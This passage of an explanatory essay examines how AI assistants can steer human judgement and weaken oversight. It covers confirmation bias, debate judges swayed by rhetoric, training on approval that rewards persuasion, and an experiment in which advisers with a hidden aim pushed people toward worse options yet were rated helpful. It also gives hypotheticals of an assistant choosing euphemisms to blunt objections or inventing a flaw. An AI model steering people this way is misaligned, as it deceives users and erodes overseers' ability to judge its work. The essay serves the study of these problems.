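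The larger danger arises when many people use the same agent. Suppose ten teams analyse the cooperative separately, and each is equally likely to choose either measure of productivity. The chance that all ten choose the same one is 1 in 512. If they all use an agent that favours yield per hectare, and each team has an 86 percent chance of following it, the chance that all ten choose yield per hectare is about 22 percent. A reader of the ten reports would take this for strong agreement among independent experts. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

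People's own preferences may be as arbitrary as a coin flip, and often depend on where they studied. But those preferences vary between analysts, so comparing their work reveals disagreements. Following the agent on one low-stakes choice probably does little harm. Following it becomes harmful when the choice depends on somebody's values, or when others take the analyst's signature as a sign of independent judgement.

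### What could reduce the influence

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. They also want the tools to make decision points visible as people work, and people to state their assumptions. They suggest that organisations settle which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them.

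Asking for the person's view first will probably not be enough. Most of the analysts who had already taken a position gave it up when the agent disagreed, much as some physicians in the heart-sound trial gave up correct diagnoses.

Turner wants to be able to explain how the conclusions would change under other choices. This would be easy in the cooperative's case, because four decisions with two options each make 16 combinations, and an agent could run all of them. If all 16 support extending the programme, the choices don't matter much. If nine support it and seven don't, the board should know that before it reads anyone's recommendation.

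### Judges who know which answer the AI favours

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for both sides on questions that have right answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. The researchers suspected that it would affect anyone who checks an AI's answer knowing that the AI is usually right.

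In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the model was usually, but not always, right. Everyone could chat with the model before answering, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Those who also read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear overall advantage. ChatGPT's arguments for and against claims from Wikipedia had a similar effect on readers.

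The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, read GPT-4's answers and researched them online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of questions that could help them check whether its argument was accurate. The list made no overall difference. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

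They may have looked mainly for support for what they had read. Someone who reads that an operation requires a certain incision will probably search for that incision, find it on a surgical website, and feel reassured, even though the page describes a different operation. This would help explain why fact-checkers did better when they saw an AI's evidence without its verdict. Perhaps the official should read the gauge records before she sees her assistant's verdict on whether the plan is safe.

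In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the transcripts from the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a language model did better together than either did alone. They report that people who got an exam question right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People did best on questions they answered without consulting the model. They may simply have answered on their own when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't.

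That strategy can outperform both the person and the model without anyone spotting a bad argument. It stops working once the model knows everything the person does. The transcripts don't prove that this is what happened, because people also ask more about hard questions. The explanation also doesn't work for the trial's story questions, since nobody had time to read the stories. The researchers found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers on those questions.

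### Why training on approval can reward persuasion

Having two AI systems argue against each other doesn't fully protect a judge from being steered. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical manipulation moved the verdicts of 369 debate judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. If developers reward AI systems for winning people's approval, they will partly be rewarding tactics that produce such shifts.

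How much depends on the judge. Suppose an assistant is right on a share *t* of questions, and the judge approves a share *g* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then

*tg* + (1 − *t*)*b*

Suppose a judge approves right answers at rate *g* and wrong answers at rate *b*. Approval then rises by *g* − *b* for each unit of increase in the assistant's accuracy. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, *g* equals *b*, and training doesn't reward the assistant for being right more often. More persuasive writing can raise both *g* and *b*, which increases the reward whether or not the answers are true.

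The table compares two judges of an assistant that is right 60 percent of the time.

| | Judge who can barely tell | Judge who can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approves right answers | 80% | 90% |
| Approves wrong answers | 70% | 20% |
| Approval at the start | 76% | 62% |
| If the assistant is right 10 points more often | 77% | 69% |
| If the judge approves 5 points more of all answers | 81% | 67% |

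The first judge rewards a small gain in persuasiveness five times as much as a large gain in accuracy, while the second rewards the gain in accuracy more. In practice, the outcome also depends on which improvement is easier to learn, and on hard questions that may well be persuasion.

This is awkward for AI-assisted deliberation, because people need an assistant most on questions they can barely judge themselves. A developer might instead reward the assistant when people say it helped them think, but an experiment published in September 2026 suggests this wouldn't work well either. In the experiment, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss ordinary financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden aim to promote a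 worse option.

The advisers with a hidden aim moved people's preferences towards worse options by up to 38 points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet most people still called them helpful, so ratings like these would give a developer very little warning. In the financial decisions, 86.8 and 78.9 percent of people called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, 86.5 percent called one of the misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 87.2 percent for the neutral one.

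### What "misleading" could mean

Critch and Krueger suspected that developers would need a definition of "misleading" precise enough to test against. The simplest candidate is that help is misleading if people are right less often with it than without it. Researchers can measure this, as Sabour and colleagues did by designing each decision to have one best option.

Accuracy can't be used to judge assistance when there is no right answer, as in the cooperative's four decisions. Average accuracy can also hide harm, since assistance may raise people's overall accuracy while they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Comparing people's assisted judgement with how they would have done alone can miss harm too. If the official's assistant hides one dangerous page and explains the rest well, she may judge the plan better than she would have alone, but the assistant has still misled her about that page.

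Misleading help could also be defined as help that leads to a decision the person would reject on fuller reflection. This definition is closest to Critch and Krueger's aim, and it also covers questions of value. An experimenter could test for this by bringing people back a week later, telling them about the assistant's preference, giving them the best case for the alternative and asking them to decide again.

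The result might depend on which argument people hear first, though. After a week's thought, an analyst might still prefer whichever criterion they first heard the case for, whether yield per hectare or costs. If the order was random, chance would have determined the analyst's decision, even though the analyst would stand by it.

The last candidate is influence that the person can't report. The Anthropic trial shows how to look for it without knowing the right answers. Researchers assign the assistant's preference at random, measure how much it shifts people's judgements, and compare that with what people say influenced them.

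Only 15 percent of analysts mentioned the agent, but this is weak evidence that the others couldn't have done so. The researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and people normally do that by giving reasons, without saying where they first heard them. A statistician who learned a method from a textbook doesn't usually name the textbook. This definition would also include a lot of harmless influence, such as the order of the pages in a report.

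The three definitions give different verdicts on the same cases:

| Case | Lower accuracy | Rejected on reflection | Influence the person can't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst adopts the agent's coin-flip preference | No | Perhaps not | Perhaps |
| Someone chooses a worse product on the advice of an AI with a hidden aim | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
| A judge knowingly relies on an AI's verdict that turns out to be wrong | Yes | Probably | No |
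| An assistant invents a flaw, and the official rejects a plan that really is unsafe | No | No | No |

In the last case, the official makes the right decision, would make it again if she knew everything, and can say exactly what convinced her. She has still been misled, because the flaw that convinced her doesn't exist. A definition therefore has to cover what the assistant tells people as well as what they decide. One possible test is whether the assistant gave them a false belief or left out something it had reason to think would change their minds.

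Developers can test their assistants before they have a perfect definition. On questions with known answers, they could randomly choose which answer the assistant favours and see whether people move further towards it when it is right than when it is wrong. If people move equally far both ways, the assistant is persuading them without helping them judge. On questions without a right answer, they could compare people who hear one side with people who hear the best case for both.

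### Changing the values people judge by

Reflection is a poor safeguard if the assistant has changed the values people rely on when they reflect. In a 2018 essay, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised the worry that even well-meaning AI systems might accidentally corrupt the values of the people they are trying to help.

Wei Dai compares human values to a machine-learning system, which can fail badly on inputs unlike those it learned from. People developed their values in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, and AI could quickly give them new powers and choices that those values are no sensible guide to. An AI that searches for whatever people like best might also find things they approve of for bad reasons, much as a slightly altered photograph can fool an image classifier.

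The official's assistant might try many descriptions of the twelve farmhouses that the plan would flood, and keep the one that draws the fewest objections from her. "Twelve low-value structures" would do better than "twelve families' homes". Her reactions would not show whether the assistant was steering her or only trying to write clearly. After several years of such reports, she might no longer think of the farmhouses as homes, and then reflection would not bring the objection back.

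Teachers, friends and novels also change people's values, and people are often grateful for it. Nobody has a precise test that separates such changes from corruption. The experiments don't settle the matter either, because an analyst who changes a statistical method within an hour hasn't necessarily changed any values. The official could at least write down her commitments before she starts using the assistant. If she later wanted to drop one, she could explain why to a colleague who hadn't used it.

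### Skill and attention over time

An overseer can object to an assistant's preference only if she still understands the work and has time to look at it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less so they could break up the task and examine the agent's work.

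Using AI may also make it harder to become such an expert. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 software developers in which AI help lowered scores on a test of how well they understood the work. The exception was developers who used the AI for explanations instead of handing it the work. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

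There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. Physicians' unaided diagnoses did not get significantly worse during the heart-sound trial, but one set of 40 recordings can't show what happens to someone who relies on an AI for five years. Some engineers at Anthropic worry about losing their skills. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* quotes one who found that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

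People overseeing AI may run out of attention before they reach the limits of their skill. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have turned to building tools that show them what the agents are doing. Such tools save time, but they also determine what people see, so each one is another assistant that could steer the overseer who relies on it.

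A heavy workload also makes people more likely to assume that a machine is right and overlook signs that it isn't, according to research that Recchia and colleagues cite. Better AI could make this worse by giving overseers less practice at finding flaws. If one plan in 200 has a serious flaw and an engineer reviews 50 a year, she will see a flawed one about once every four years. The authority could slip plans with known faults into her work, which would keep her in practice and show how many she catches.

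It will also need people to replace her. Rousse and Scapini, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, ask how anyone will learn to direct AI systems if AI takes over the work that used to build experts' intuition. They propose apprenticeships in which novices, guided by human mentors, use AI in ways that build their judgement instead of replacing it. They call this proposal exploratory, and employers may not want to pay for it. Anthropic, for example, has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.
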